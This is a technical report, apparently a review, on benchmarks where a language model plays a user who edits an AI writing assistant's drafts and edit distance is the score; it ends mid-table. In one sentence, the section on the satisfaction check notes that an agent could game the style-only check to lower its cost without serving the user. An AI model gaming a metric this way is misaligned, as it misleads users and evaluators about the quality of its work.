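# Simulated Editing Users and Edit-Distance Cost in Interactive Writing Benchmarks

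## What these benchmarks test and where the idea came from

Interactive writing benchmarks test how well an AI writing assistant adapts to one person's taste by measuring how much of its writing that person changes. In some of them, a language model plays the person. Researchers give this model a hidden description of a style, and it rewrites the assistant's texts to match. The assistant's score is the total amount of rewriting over many rounds. These benchmarks are modeled on PRELUDE (short for "preference learning from user's direct edits"), from Gao, Taymanov and colleagues' *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024).

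In PRELUDE, for example, the assistant might receive an encyclopedia article about Puerto Plata, a northern province of the Dominican Republic, and summarize it in paragraphs. One sentence names the capital, San Felipe de Puerto Plata, and adds that the name comes from silver clouds Columbus saw on a nearby mountain in 1493. The user wanted notes, so they turn the summary into bullet points and shorten that sentence to "Capital: San Felipe de Puerto Plata". A program then counts the changes between the two texts and adds the count to the assistant's running total. The assistant sees the edited version, without an explanation, before it receives the next document.

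The *agent* is the assistant under test, made up of a language model and whatever machinery it has for using past rounds. A *prompt* is the text that goes into a language model. The agent writes a *draft*, which the user edits into a *revision*. The *simulated user* is the language model that plays the person, and the *preference profile* is the hidden description of what that person likes. For encyclopedia articles, the profile is "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". A "preference" in PRELUDE is therefore a description in words, rather than a choice between two answers as in most work on training language models.

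### The protocol

The interaction runs for $T$ rounds. In round $t$:

1. The user supplies a context $x_t$, such as an article to summarize or notes to turn into an email.
2. The agent makes a guess $f_t$ at the profile, using the contexts, drafts and revisions of all earlier rounds, and writes a draft $y_t$ with that guess in mind.
3. The user turns the draft into a revision $y'_t$, following the true profile $f^*_t$. A user who is content changes nothing, so that $y'_t = y_t$. (The simulated user first gives a yes-or-no verdict on the draft and rewrites only after a no.)
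4. The agent incurs a cost $c_t = \Delta_{\text{edit}}(y_t, y'_t)$. This is the *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of tokens that turns the draft into the revision. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that language models read and write.
5. The round joins the history, and round $t+1$ begins.

The agent's objective is to make the *cumulative edit cost* as small as possible:

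$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t$$

There is no separate training period, so if an agent needs fifty rounds to learn what the user likes, the edit distance from those rounds still counts toward its final total.

Gao and colleagues set $T = 200$ and built two tasks, summarizing documents and writing emails from notes. The summarization task mixes five kinds of document in random order, forty of each, and every kind has its own profile. For example, news articles should become stories for young children, and abstracts of scientific papers should become tweets with emojis. The email task has four kinds of notes, fifty of each. Only the simulated user knows which kind of document is being used, so the agent has to learn several sets of preferences and when each one applies.

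A later version of the protocol puts a learning phase in front. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, first give the agent a log of past contexts, drafts and revisions, from which it can adjust the weights of its language model, and only then start counting. They also write the user down as a probability distribution $q(y' \mid x, y)$ over possible revisions, unknown to the agent. The cost of a draft is then an average over what this user might do to it:

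$$c(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim q(\cdot \mid x, y)}\left[\Delta_{\text{edit}}(y, y')\right]$$

Because the score depends on $q$, the same draft has a low edit-distance cost with a user who edits lightly and a high one with a user who rewrites everything, even if both like exactly the same style. The score therefore describes the agent together with that particular editor.

### Why learn from edits

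Developers usually teach language models what people like through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which paid annotators compare two answers and mark the better one. This is expensive, and Misra and colleagues add that the labels typically need a quality check. Asking ordinary users for comparisons would also be awkward. A writing assistant normally returns one draft, so users rarely have two to compare, as Gao and colleagues point out in the slides for their talk.

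People who need a text for their own purposes fix what is wrong with it without being asked. Because they have a stake in the result, Misra and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that their edits are of decent quality. Editing also suits people who could not have stated their preferences in advance. Most users are not skilled at writing prompts, and some are not fully aware of their preferences until they see a draft that violates them.

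Edits are also technically attractive because a single edited draft provides a text to imitate (the revision), a comparison (the revision is better than the draft) and a measure of how much the user changed (the edit distance). Researchers usually study learning from each of these separately, and Misra and colleagues' paper is largely about how to combine them.

Edits are implicit feedback, so they don't reveal the user's reasons. A user may delete a sentence because it is false, dull or too long. Edits may also be scarcer than the argument requires. In the same slides, Gao and colleagues describe edit feedback as abundant. But *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports experiments that asked writers to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their own opinion, and the edits were "much rarer and smaller than we had anticipated".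 The researchers had planned to analyze edit distance in their first study, but instead recorded whether each writer had made any edit. If people often leave the text alone even when asked to edit it, an unchanged draft in ordinary use is weak evidence that the user liked it.

### Why simulate the user

Edits are appealing as feedback because real people make them for free, but these benchmarks have a language model make them instead, mostly for practical reasons. In *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) simulate such feedback because collecting it from humans "would be too expensive for our experiments".

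Gao and colleagues compared twelve agents, counting variants, on two tasks of 200 rounds each, and ran everything three times with different random draws of documents. That makes 14,400 rounds, and in each one somebody has to read a draft and perhaps rewrite it. For a check with human editors, they had three people go through 20 texts.

Speed also matters because the agent cannot write draft 51 until it receives revision 50. A person would need days to complete 200 rounds and would get tired, and their preferences, such as whether to use emojis, might change.

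A simulated user also allows more controlled comparisons. Within each repetition, all of Gao and colleagues' agents met the same documents in the same order, and each worked with an editor that had the same profiles and no memory of the other agents. A person who had already summarized the Puerto Plata article with one assistant would bring opinions from that work to the next assistant's draft.

For this report, the most important reason to simulate users is that their true preferences are known. Each simulated user's preferences are stored as text, which allows measurements that would be impossible with real people. Researchers can compare the agent's guess with the right answer. They can also build an *oracle agent*, which receives the true profile at the start of each round, and compare it with a *no-learning agent*, which ignores all past edits. The two serve as reference points for good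 and poor performance.

All of this depends on the language model editing roughly as a person with that profile would, and the practical advantages are not evidence that it does.

### Simulated correctors in machine translation

Translation researchers were replacing human correctors with programs or calculations long before language models could edit prose. TransType was a prototype that suggested completions while a translator typed. Langlais (2000) worked through one sentence with a "hypothetical user", who saved over 60% of the keystrokes when the program completed single words and about 85% when it could propose longer units. Langlais (2002) estimates a saving of around two thirds for single words, assuming the user reads the proposals carefully and accepts them deliberately. That estimate counts only keystrokes, so it leaves out the effort of reading the proposals. Ten translators also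 used the prototype in the laboratory in spring 2000, each for more than an hour.

The successor project, TransType2, proposed whole sentences. *Statistical Approaches to Computer-Assisted Translation* (Barrachina, Bender and colleagues, 2009) describes how the translator accepts the beginning of a proposal and types a correction where it goes wrong. The system then computes a new ending, and the two steps repeat until the sentence is right. The researchers tested the systems in offline experiments that simulated this exchange, and professional translators also used them in field trials.

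Programs that simulate a translator normally use a reference translation, a finished human translation of the same sentence, as the text the translator would have typed. Sokolov, Riezler and Cohen (2015), in *Coactive Learning for Interactive Machine Translation*, note that most work on learning from corrections had relied on such "simulated post-editing" (post-editing is the translators' term for correcting machine output by hand). *IMTLab* (2023), an open-source platform for testing interactive translation systems, includes five simulated translators of this type. One of them changes the machine's draft into the reference in a single turn, by the shortest sequence of edits. It is the most similar to the simulated user in PRELUDE and uses the same edit distance. Other simulations measure effort in finer units. *Segment-Based Interactive Machine Translation for Pre-trained Models* (2024)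 gives an example in which the simulated user reaches a perfect translation with three wordstrokes and ten mouse actions.

A reference is limited because it contains only one right answer. In an example from *Interactive-Predictive Neural Machine Translation through Reinforcement and Imitation* (2019), a simulated user rejects "amount" as a translation of the German *Menge* because the reference has "quantity", though both words are fine. Worse, the system learns from the rejection to avoid a good word.

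A preference profile avoids this problem. Many different summaries of the Puerto Plata article are brief, parallel and in bullet points, and a language model can in principle accept any of them. But a reference text exists before the agent writes anything, so each draft has a fixed distance from it. PRELUDE's simulated user writes the target after reading the draft, and its instructions ask for a revision that meets the style but don't ask it to change as little as possible. The program still computes the minimum edit distance between the draft and the revision, but that distance can include changes the style didn't require.

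### Coactive learning

The theory behind these benchmarks comes from coactive learning, which Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) proposed in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*. A system shows the user an object $y_t$, and the user returns a somewhat better one, $\bar{y}_t$, which need not be the best possible. Their main example is web search. If a search engine lists pages A, B, C, D and the user clicks on B and D, the system can infer that the order B, D, A, C would have been better. Another of their examples is a user correcting a machine translation.

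"Better" refers to a utility function $U$ that belongs to the user and that the system never observes. The system's failure is its average regret, the gap in utility between the best object $y^*_t$ and the one it showed:

$$\mathrm{REG}_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(U(x_t, y^*_t) - U(x_t, y_t)\right)$$

Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that weak feedback is enough to reduce average regret. If each user response closes at least a fixed fraction of the gap to the best object, and utility is a weighted sum of features, then a simple algorithm's average regret over $T$ rounds shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$. Quadrupling the number of rounds therefore halves the bound. They also used search logs from 16 students to check whether real users provide such feedback. The ranking inferred from clicks was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%.

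Tucker and colleagues applied the idea to language models, with edited drafts as the improved objects. One of their simulated editors is crude and uses a stronger model to rewrite only the last few tokens of the draft. On a summarization task, the agent improved even when this editor rewrote only the last five tokens.

PRELUDE resembles coactive learning with a language model as the user, but it uses the length of the user's edits as the score. In coactive learning, an edit shows the direction of improvement, and its length doesn't affect the regret. Text with higher utility doesn't always need a shorter edit, as Sokolov and colleagues found in translation. For each of 5,725 machine translations, they picked an alternative with higher utility, under a utility function they had fitted to human corrections. The alternative was closer to the human-corrected text in 52% of cases, equally close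 in 24%, and farther away in 24%, measured by translation edit rate, a relative of edit distance.

### The assumption underneath

Gao and colleagues explicitly assume that if the agent in PRELUDE infers the true profile, so that $f_t = f^*_t$, the user's edits will be as small as possible. This assumption connects edit distance to preferences. They add in a footnote that the minimum may be above zero, since the agent may be bad at writing in a style it has correctly identified, and the user may make edits that do not match the profile. They include the oracle agent to show how low the cost can go in practice.

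Some later papers kept the tasks but dropped the editing. *PREDICT* (2024) introduced a replacement called PLUME, in which the user and the agent each write their own version from the same article or notes. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) develops PLUME further. Its reasons for dropping the editing include that it is ambiguous whether a given draft should incur a cost at all, and that an agent's draft can influence what the user writes. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) returned to learning from edited summaries, with simulated users who each keep the same target audience across 20 articles.

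Gao and colleagues assume that an agent that knows the profile will see few edits. Anyone who takes a low score as a sign of learning must also assume the reverse, that an agent that sees few edits knows the profile. The reverse does not follow from their assumption and could be false even if their assumption holds in every round.

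## How the simulated user decides and edits

In PRELUDE, GPT-4 simulates the editor. It gives a yes-or-no verdict on the draft using one short prompt and, if the verdict is no, rewrites the draft using another. Both prompts contain one of nine preference profiles.

### The nine profiles

Gao and colleagues wrote one profile for each kind of document, with an imagined purpose in mind.

| Task | Document | Imagined purpose | Preference profile |
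|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | News article | telling children about politics | targeted to young children, storytelling, short sentences, playful language, interactive, positive |
| Summary | Reddit post | developing a character in fiction | second person narrative, brief, show emotions, invoke personal reflection, immersive |
| Summary | Encyclopedia article | taking notes | bullet points, parallel structure, brief |
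| Summary | Abstract of a scientific paper | publicizing the paper | tweet style, simple English, inquisitive, skillful foreshadowing, with emojis |
| Summary | Movie review | finding the main opinions fast | question answering style, direct, concise |
| Email | Personal problem | keeping in touch with friends | informal, conversational, short, no closing |
| Email | Review of a paper | giving a colleague feedback | casual tone, positive, clear, call to action |
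| Email | Tweet about a paper | networking with researchers | engaging, personalized, professional tone, thankful closing |
| Email | Summary of a paper | reporting progress to a superior | structured, straight to the points, respectful, professional greeting and closing |

The document's source determines the user's profile. If $d_t$ is the source in round $t$, the true profile is $f^*_t = F(d_t)$, where $F$ is a table lookup. A program does the lookup and pastes the profile into GPT-4's prompts.

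This rule depends on the type of document and the task, not on the subject. An encyclopedia article on a film calls for bullet points, while a review of the same film calls for questions and answers. The two tasks share a collection of Reddit posts, but a post about a difficult neighbor would become an immersive second-person story in one and a casual email in the other.

The agent isn't told each document's source, so the user's preferences seem to change unpredictably over the 200 shuffled rounds. The agent may learn from an encyclopedia article that the user likes bullet points, then get a news article that the user wants turned into a children's story.

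The profiles are not equally demanding. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* notes that some entries barely affect the text, either because their meaning is vague ("skillful foreshadowing") or because language models write that way anyway ("clear"). Four of the five summarization profiles include some preference for brevity. The paper lists only "question answering style" for movie reviews, so the simulated user has one thing to ask for there, compared with six for news articles.

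### The satisfaction check and the rewrite step

The first prompt is the satisfaction check. For a summary, it contains the article, the draft and a question about whether the summary is "good for person who would love to use the following style". The profile follows, with an instruction to answer yes or no. In the email version, the notes replace the article and the question refers to "a user who wants the following style". If GPT-4 answers yes, the program copies the draft as the revision, so the edit cost is zero.

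If GPT-4 answers no, it gets the second prompt, which asks for a rewrite. This prompt contains the draft, the profile, and the instruction "Please revise the above summary of an article to meet your style". For emails, the prompt first instructs GPT-4 to assume that it prefers the style in the profile.

The second prompt doesn't include the source document, so GPT-4 can reorder, reword or cut what the draft contains, but it can't restore the article's main point if the draft left it out. The satisfaction check does include the document, and a model that notices a serious error might well answer no. But the question is about style, not whether the summary is accurate or complete. An agent could exploit this to lower its edit-distance cost without serving the user.

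Gao and colleagues added the check because GPT-4, when asked to edit directly, always made changes, even to drafts that already satisfied the profile. Without the check, even the oracle agent, which is given the profile, would incur an edit cost in every round, and part of the measured cost would come from GPT-4's tendency to rewrite.

The check gives one yes-or-no answer for a profile with up to six preferences, and the prompt doesn't specify how many of them a draft must satisfy. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* objects that this answer cannot distinguish a draft that meets 65% of the preferences from one that meets all of them. If both get a yes, both have an edit cost of zero, and the agent has no incentive to improve the weaker one.

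The two steps can be written as one formula. Let $a(x, y)$ be the probability that the simulated user accepts draft $y$ for document $x$, and let $r(y' \mid y, f^*)$ be the probability that the rewrite step turns $y$ into $y'$. The distribution over revisions is then

$$q(y' \mid x, y) = a(x,y)\,\mathbb{1}[y' = y] + \bigl(1 - a(x,y)\bigr)\, r(y' \mid y, f^*)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[y' = y]$ equals 1 if the revision is identical to the draft and 0 otherwise. Accepted drafts cost nothing, so the average cost is

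$$c(x,y) = \bigl(1 - a(x,y)\bigr)\;\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim r}\left[\Delta_{\text{edit}}(y, y')\right]$$

If the user accepts a draft half the time and otherwise changes it by 120 tokens, its average edit-distance cost is 60. A draft that the user always rejects but changes by only 60 tokens has the same average cost. An agent can thus lower its cost by getting more drafts accepted or by reducing how much the user changes the rejected ones, and the total cost is not enough to tell which happened.

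### What the edits look like

One of the edits that Gao and colleagues published starts from a news summary about a diamond robbery in New York. The agent wrote this draft without any profile, so it is ordinary news prose. Its first sentence reports that Leon Fenner, "the suspected gunman" in a $2 million heist at Watch Standard Jewelry, was arrested in Maryland. The draft also mentions an injury to the owner's elderly father, an accomplice named Rondu Frisby, 20 stolen watches and an upcoming federal court appearance.

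The news profile specifies a children's story, and the revision begins "Once upon a time in the big, bustling city of New York". Fenner and Frisby become "two not-so-nice men" who tiptoe into the shop while everyone watches the parade. The revision keeps the names, places and date but almost none of the wording, so the edit distance is close to what it would be if the user had thrown the draft away.

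The revision is playful and tells a story, as the profile specifies. But the profile also specifies short sentences, and the revision's first sentence has 33 words, ten more than the draft's. PRELUDE never runs the satisfaction check on revisions, so the agent has to learn from whatever GPT-4 wrote, including the parts that don't fit the profile.

The revision also changes the facts by saying the men "accidentally hurt" the owner's father, whereas the draft says only that the robbery led to his injury. The invented accident softens the story for children, but GPT-4 couldn't have checked whether it was true because the article wasn't in its prompt.

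Other revisions stay closer to the draft, and sometimes keep features that the user's preference doesn't call for. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* gives an example in which the task is to summarize an article about hot dogs. The true preference is a style for young children, but the agent has wrongly inferred a question-and-answer style and drafts four questions with answers. The simulated user rejects the draft and rewrites it with words like "yummy", but keeps all four questions. When the same kind of user summarizes the article directly, it writes two plain paragraphs with no questions.

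The agent in this example will probably learn the wrong lesson, because it guessed that the user likes questions and answers and the user's revision kept them. A later draft in the same format would also look closer to the user's "own" text than it should. Both problems arise because the user's revision $r$ in the formula above depends on the agent's draft $y$ as well as on the profile.

### Other simulated editors

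Later studies changed the model behind the user, the form of the profile and the amount of the profile that the user applies.

*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* keeps the two steps but has GPT-4o play the user. Its profiles describe an audience and a goal, whereas PRELUDE's list features of style. In one profile, the audience is managers and CEOs, who receive hundreds of memos a day and should understand all the facts in under 30 seconds. In another, it is young adults on social media, and the goal is to get as many comments as possible. The other two audiences are young children watching television and high-school students in class. GPT-4o has to work out what style would serve the goal, so two rewrites for the same audience can differ more than two rewrites into bullet points would.

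In this version, the satisfaction check contains only the summary and the description of the audience. Neither step includes the article, so neither could catch a factual error by comparing the summary with it.

The study also ran its simulation without the check, and GPT-4o tended to rewrite heavily, as Gao and colleagues had found with GPT-4. In one case, the agent's lively summary for children about the internet domain .io began "Hey there, awesome explorers of the digital world!" The simulated user changed this to "Hello, little adventurers of the digital playground!" and reworked the rest in a similar style. It also turned the web address endings .io, .ac and .sh into islands that a clever man named Paul had found. The study suggests that the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, may explain such heavy edits.

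Misra and colleagues build two versions of the user from Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model. The *strong user* edits with every entry of the profile in mind. The *weak user* considers only a random subset of the entries in each interaction. If the profile is "second person narrative, brief, show emotions, invoke personal reflection, immersive", a weak user might shorten the draft and put it in the second person, but do nothing about emotions. Five entries have 31 possible subsets, so the weak user can edit the same draft in many different ways.

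The weak user represents people who prefer to make small edits. Misra and colleagues had the weak and strong users each edit 30,000 drafts, 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails, to produce logs for agents to learn from. The strong user then did all the editing in the 200 test rounds. An agent trained on the weak user's logs must therefore infer the full profile from edits that each show only part of it. When a profile has only one entry, the weak user has nothing to leave out, so it behaves like the strong one. A further test replaced Qwen with Llama 3.3 70B as the editor, to check whether agents had learned the profiles or how one model edits.

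They also changed the source documents to books, scientific abstracts, legislation and scientific articles, but the profiles still come from PRELUDE. One of their examples pairs a passage about a ruined kingdom with the question-and-answer style that Gao and colleagues had assigned to movie reviews.

Misra and colleagues argue that the same text would ultimately satisfy both the strong and weak users, because a text that satisfies the whole profile also satisfies any part of it. This is true of the profile, but the cost also depends on whether the user stops editing once satisfied. According to the appendix, the experiments used PRELUDE's published framework, which suggests that they kept its satisfaction check. However, Misra and colleagues don't mention the check or print the user's prompts anywhere in the paper or appendix, and in the main text they describe the user as generating an edit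 from the draft, the context and the profile. If the check was removed and Qwen rewrites as readily as GPT-4 did, even a perfect draft would have a cost, which might differ between the two users.

Some simulated users with profiles, such as PLUME's, don't edit at all. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), simulated users work on documents by sending messages to the assistant. Part of their profile describes the style of those messages using fifteen traits, such as the frequency of spelling mistakes and the level of formality. These users tell the assistant what to change, so there is no revision by the user from which to calculate an edit distance.

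### The balance equation

Misra and colleagues also study users in theory, defining a user as any distribution $q(y' \mid x, y)$ that satisfies two conditions comparing the user with an optimal agent. This definition doesn't involve prompts or profiles.

An agent's *policy* $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it writes $y$ when given $x$. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the policy of the agent that wrote the drafts in the log. The optimal policy $\pi_\star$ favors drafts with a low edit cost without straying too far from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

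$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-c(x,y)/\beta}$$

The number $\beta > 0$ controls the trade-off. When $\beta$ is small, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the cheapest drafts.

The first condition is the *balance equation*:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi_\star(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\star(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose the optimal agent is three times as likely to write a certain list as a certain paragraph. A user shown the paragraph must then be three times as likely to turn it into the list as a user shown the list is to turn it into the paragraph. Users can make a text worse, but the reverse edit, which improves it, is more likely by a fixed ratio.

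The second condition is that the user can always reach the best text. If $y^\star$ is the text with the highest probability under $\pi_\star$, then for every draft $y$

$$q(y^\star \mid x, y) \geq \gamma_{\min}(x) > 0$$

From these conditions, Misra and colleagues prove that editing brings an agent's texts closer to the optimum. Write $q \circ \pi$ for the distribution of revisions when the drafts come from $\pi$. Then

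$$\lVert q \circ \pi - \pi_\star \rVert_{\text{TV}} \leq (1 - \gamma_{\min})\,\lVert \pi - \pi_\star \rVert_{\text{TV}}$$

The distance here is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of texts. The result is a contraction, meaning that each round of editing shrinks the distance by at least a fixed factor.

In one example, only two texts are possible, a paragraph and a list, and the original agent is equally likely to write either. Changing one into the other takes 10 token edits. The user turns a paragraph into a list 60% of the time and a list into a paragraph 20% of the time, and otherwise makes no change.

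The expected cost is $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ for a paragraph and $0.2 \times 10 = 2$ for a list. The balance equation is then $0.6 / 0.2 = e^{(6-2)/\beta}$. The left side equals 3, so the equation holds if $\beta = 4/\ln 3 \approx 3.64$. The optimal agent therefore writes lists 75% of the time and paragraphs 25% of the time.

An agent that writes only paragraphs produces lists 0% of the time, so its distance from the optimum is 0.75. After the user's edits, 60% of the texts are lists and the distance is 0.15. A second round of edits would raise the share of lists to 72% and reduce the distance to 0.03. The user is least likely to end up with a list when starting from a paragraph, and that chance is 60%, so $\gamma_{\min} = 0.6$ and the theorem guarantees only that the first round will reduce the distance to 0.30 or less. The share of lists stops changing at 75%, because in every 100 texts the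 user then turns 15 paragraphs into lists and 15 lists into paragraphs.

The result gives a reason to train an agent to imitate revisions, since they are closer to the optimum than the drafts were. The balance equation also justifies treating each edit as a comparison that the revision won. Misra and colleagues show that such comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption in preference training, in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between two scores. Here the score is the edit cost. If the log contains the same two texts, one as the draft and the other as the revision, the probability that $y'$ was the revision is

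$$P(y' \succ y) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{c(x,y) - c(x,y')}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. In the example this gives 75% for the list, and the log would show the same: of every four edits that change the format, three turn a paragraph into a list.

### Editors who break the assumptions

Misra and colleagues show that the conditions can hold together by constructing a user who chooses among $N$ texts. This user produces the best text with probability $\gamma_{\min} + (1 - \gamma_{\min})/N$ and each of the others with probability $(1 - \gamma_{\min})/N$. These probabilities are the same for every draft, so the user ignores the draft and writes independently, like PLUME's user. The example gives little reason to think that editors satisfy the conditions.

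A sensible editor who never makes a good draft worse violates the balance equation. If the user in the two-text example never turned a list into a paragraph, the denominator on the left side would be zero, while the right side would be finite for any $\beta$ above zero. With two texts this is only a mild problem, because such a user is the limit of users who satisfy the equation as $\beta$ shrinks toward zero.

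The problem becomes serious when there are several good texts. Suppose two different lists both fit the profile and the user accepts both. The user never edits either list into the other, so there is no single best text that the user can reach from every draft. If one agent writes only the first list and another writes only the second, the user returns both drafts unchanged, and the agents' policies never converge. PRELUDE's satisfaction check is meant to make the user behave this way. If the check works reliably, the theory does not cover PRELUDE's user, or Qwen in Misra and colleagues' experiments if they kept the check.

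Even for a user without a check, $\gamma_{\min}$ is likely to be tiny, because it is the probability of writing one particular text exactly. If the best text has 100 tokens and the user has a 90% chance of choosing each one correctly, the user produces the whole text about 3 times in 100,000. The theorem would then guarantee almost no progress per round. The condition makes more sense if $y^\star$ stands for a whole class of equally good texts, but the balance equation is about individual texts, so the theory would have to be restated for classes.

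In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, all the human participants who worked with one of the agents appeared to edit mostly by cutting sentences. Someone who only deletes can't reverse their edits, so the balance equation fails. They also can't reach the best text if it contains a word missing from the draft.

People who do reword a draft may still end up far from what they would have written on their own. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, asked 81 people to edit a language model's drafts for writing tasks where personal style mattered to them. Editing moved the texts toward the participants' own style, consistent with the contraction result, but the edited texts remained closer in style to the model's writing than to what the participants wrote without help. If a person's unassisted writing is the optimum,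 these editors have only a small chance of reaching it from a model's draft. Misra and colleagues' theory allows for such editors, but the smaller that chance is, the less an agent can gain by imitating their revisions.

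## How the edit cost is calculated

The program computes the edit cost from the draft and the revision alone. It does not use the profile or the order in which the user made the changes. Gao et al. and Misra et al. both use Levenshtein distance, but they split texts into different units, and only Misra et al. divide their main score by length. Such choices can change which agent scores better.

### Levenshtein distance

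In Levenshtein distance, every insertion, deletion or substitution costs 1, so the distance is the number of operations in the shortest sequence that works.

The standard way to find it is to start with the beginnings of the two texts and build up. Let the draft consist of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and the revision of tokens $b_1, \dots, b_m$. Write $D(i,j)$ for the distance between the first $i$ tokens of the draft and the first $j$ tokens of the revision. Turning $i$ tokens into an empty text takes $i$ deletions, and turning an empty text into $j$ tokens takes $j$ insertions, so $D(i,0) = i$ and $D(0,j) = j$. All other values follow from

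$$D(i,j) = \min\begin{cases} D(i-1,\,j) + 1 & \text{(delete } a_i\text{)}\\ D(i,\,j-1) + 1 & \text{(insert } b_j\text{)}\\ D(i-1,\,j-1) + \mathbb{1}[a_i \neq b_j] & \text{(keep or substitute)}\end{cases}$$

The last line adds 0 if the two tokens are the same and 1 if they differ. The distance between the full texts is $D(n,m)$.

Suppose the draft is "the report is now ready" and the user changes it to "report ready now". Counting whole words, the table looks like this:

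| | (empty) | report | ready | now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| the | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| report | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| is | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| now | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| ready | 5 | 4 | 3 | **3** |

The bottom-right cell gives a distance of 3. *Unified Compression-Based Acceleration of Edit-Distance Computation* (2010) treats such a table as a grid, where the distance is the weight of the lightest path from the top-left corner to the bottom-right. A step down deletes a word, a step right inserts one, and a diagonal step keeps or replaces one.

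Here the shortest path takes three edits: it deletes "the", replaces "is" with "ready", and deletes the old "ready", keeping "report" and "now". No other path is as short. A person would probably delete "the" and "is" and then swap the last two words, making four edits if each swapped word counts as a substitution. The distance is therefore the minimum number of edits, calculated afterwards, and may not match what the user did.

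The lengths of the two texts limit how small or large the distance can be:

$$|n - m| \;\leq\; \Delta_{\text{edit}} \;\leq\; \max(n, m)$$

The edit distance is at least the difference in length between the two texts, because each insertion or deletion changes the length by one token and a substitution doesn't change it. The distance is at most the length of the longer text, since the user could overwrite the draft token by token and then add or delete whatever is left over. In the example, the bounds are 2 and 5.

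The lower bound matters in PRELUDE because many of its profiles ask for brevity. Cutting a 300-token draft to 100 tokens has an edit cost of at least 200, however well the draft matched the rest of the profile. The edit cost reaches the upper bound when the two texts have no tokens in common.

### What the count leaves out

Levenshtein distance has no operation for moving text. Suppose a user cuts the first 40 tokens of a 100-token draft and pastes them at the end. The program counts this single move as 40 deletions and 40 insertions, so the cost is about 80. It may be slightly lower if words like "the" occur in both parts and can be matched. Moving the first 50 tokens has a cost of about 100, the same as replacing the entire draft with new text.

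The count also doesn't reflect how much a change matters. Correcting a wrong year and replacing a comma with a semicolon each count as one word-level edit. Additions and deletions also count equally, so deleting a 50-token paragraph adds as much to the total as writing a new one of that length.

A small distance also doesn't mean that two texts are in the same style. In an example from *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, GPT-4o summarized an encyclopedia article on hot dogs three times. It wrote two haikus from identical prompts and one plain sentence from a prompt that asked for a single short sentence. The two haikus are 17 edits apart, but the first haiku is only 16 edits from the plain sentence, partly because they share several words in the same order. The haiku begins "A sausage in bun" and the sentence begins "A hot dog is a sausage in a bun".

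The same paper's preference-match score is a language model's rating, from -2 to +2, of how clearly a text shows a preference. Both haikus get +2 for "use a haiku" and the sentence gets -2. The model's task is easier because it is given the preference along with the text, while the edit distance compares only the words.

A difference of one edit among three short texts proves little by itself. The three summaries were also written independently, whereas a revision in PRELUDE starts from the draft and usually keeps some of its wording. The example therefore applies most directly to PLUME, where the user and the agent write separately, and to rounds in PRELUDE where the user rewrites nearly everything. In those rounds, the distance depends mostly on how long the texts are and which words they share. *PREDICT* also reports that the distance can vary widely between texts generated from the same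 preferences, so an agent can make the same guess about a user's preferences twice and incur quite different edit costs.

### Tokens or words

Gao and colleagues count tokens with Tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenizer, which splits many longer words into pieces. Misra and colleagues describe their distance in terms of "sub-tokens" when they set up the problem, but they use the word tokenizer from NLTK, a language-processing library, in their experiments.

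The edit cost of an individual change depends on the unit being counted. If a tokenizer splits an emoji into three pieces, adding it counts as three edits, but it would count as one in a program that counts words and symbols. With such a tokenizer, leaving out emojis would add heavily to the edit cost of an agent that writes tweets about scientific papers.

Spaces can also affect the distance. Tiktoken normally attaches a space to the word after it, so "report" at the start of a text and "report" in the middle of a sentence are different tokens. In the example above, deleting "the" moves "report" to the start, which raises the distance from 3 to 4. One extra edit is trivial, but it means totals from the two studies are in different units even before dividing by length.

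### Raw totals and normalized distances

PRELUDE's main score is the raw total of edit distances over 200 rounds. Gao and colleagues point out that outliers can distort it because the distance in a single round has no limit, so a few very long drafts are enough to skew the total. Some of the agents that Misra and colleagues trained tended to repeat themselves until they reached the 1,000-token limit, and the researchers had to cut off the repetitions before scoring.

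Suppose the user cuts the agent's text from 1,000 tokens to 100 in 10 of 200 rounds. Each of those rounds has an edit cost of at least 900, for a total of at least 9,000. If the other 190 rounds have an edit cost of 20 each, they add 3,800, so 5% of the rounds account for at least 70% of the total.

*Normalizing* the distance, or dividing it by a text length, reduces this effect. In an appendix, Gao and colleagues divide by the length of the longer text:

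$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{edit}}(y, y')}{\max(|y|, |y'|)}$$

This value is never above 1, because the distance is never greater than the longer length. (Their printed formula has the draft's length in the denominator, but they explain in words that they use the maximum.) Misra and colleagues divide by the draft's length instead:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{edit}}(y, y')}{|y|}$$

This value can be greater than 1 when the revision is longer than the draft. The two versions agree on small corrections but can differ greatly when the user expands a short text:

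| What the user does | Raw distance | Divided by longer text | Divided by draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces 10 tokens of a 100-token draft | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
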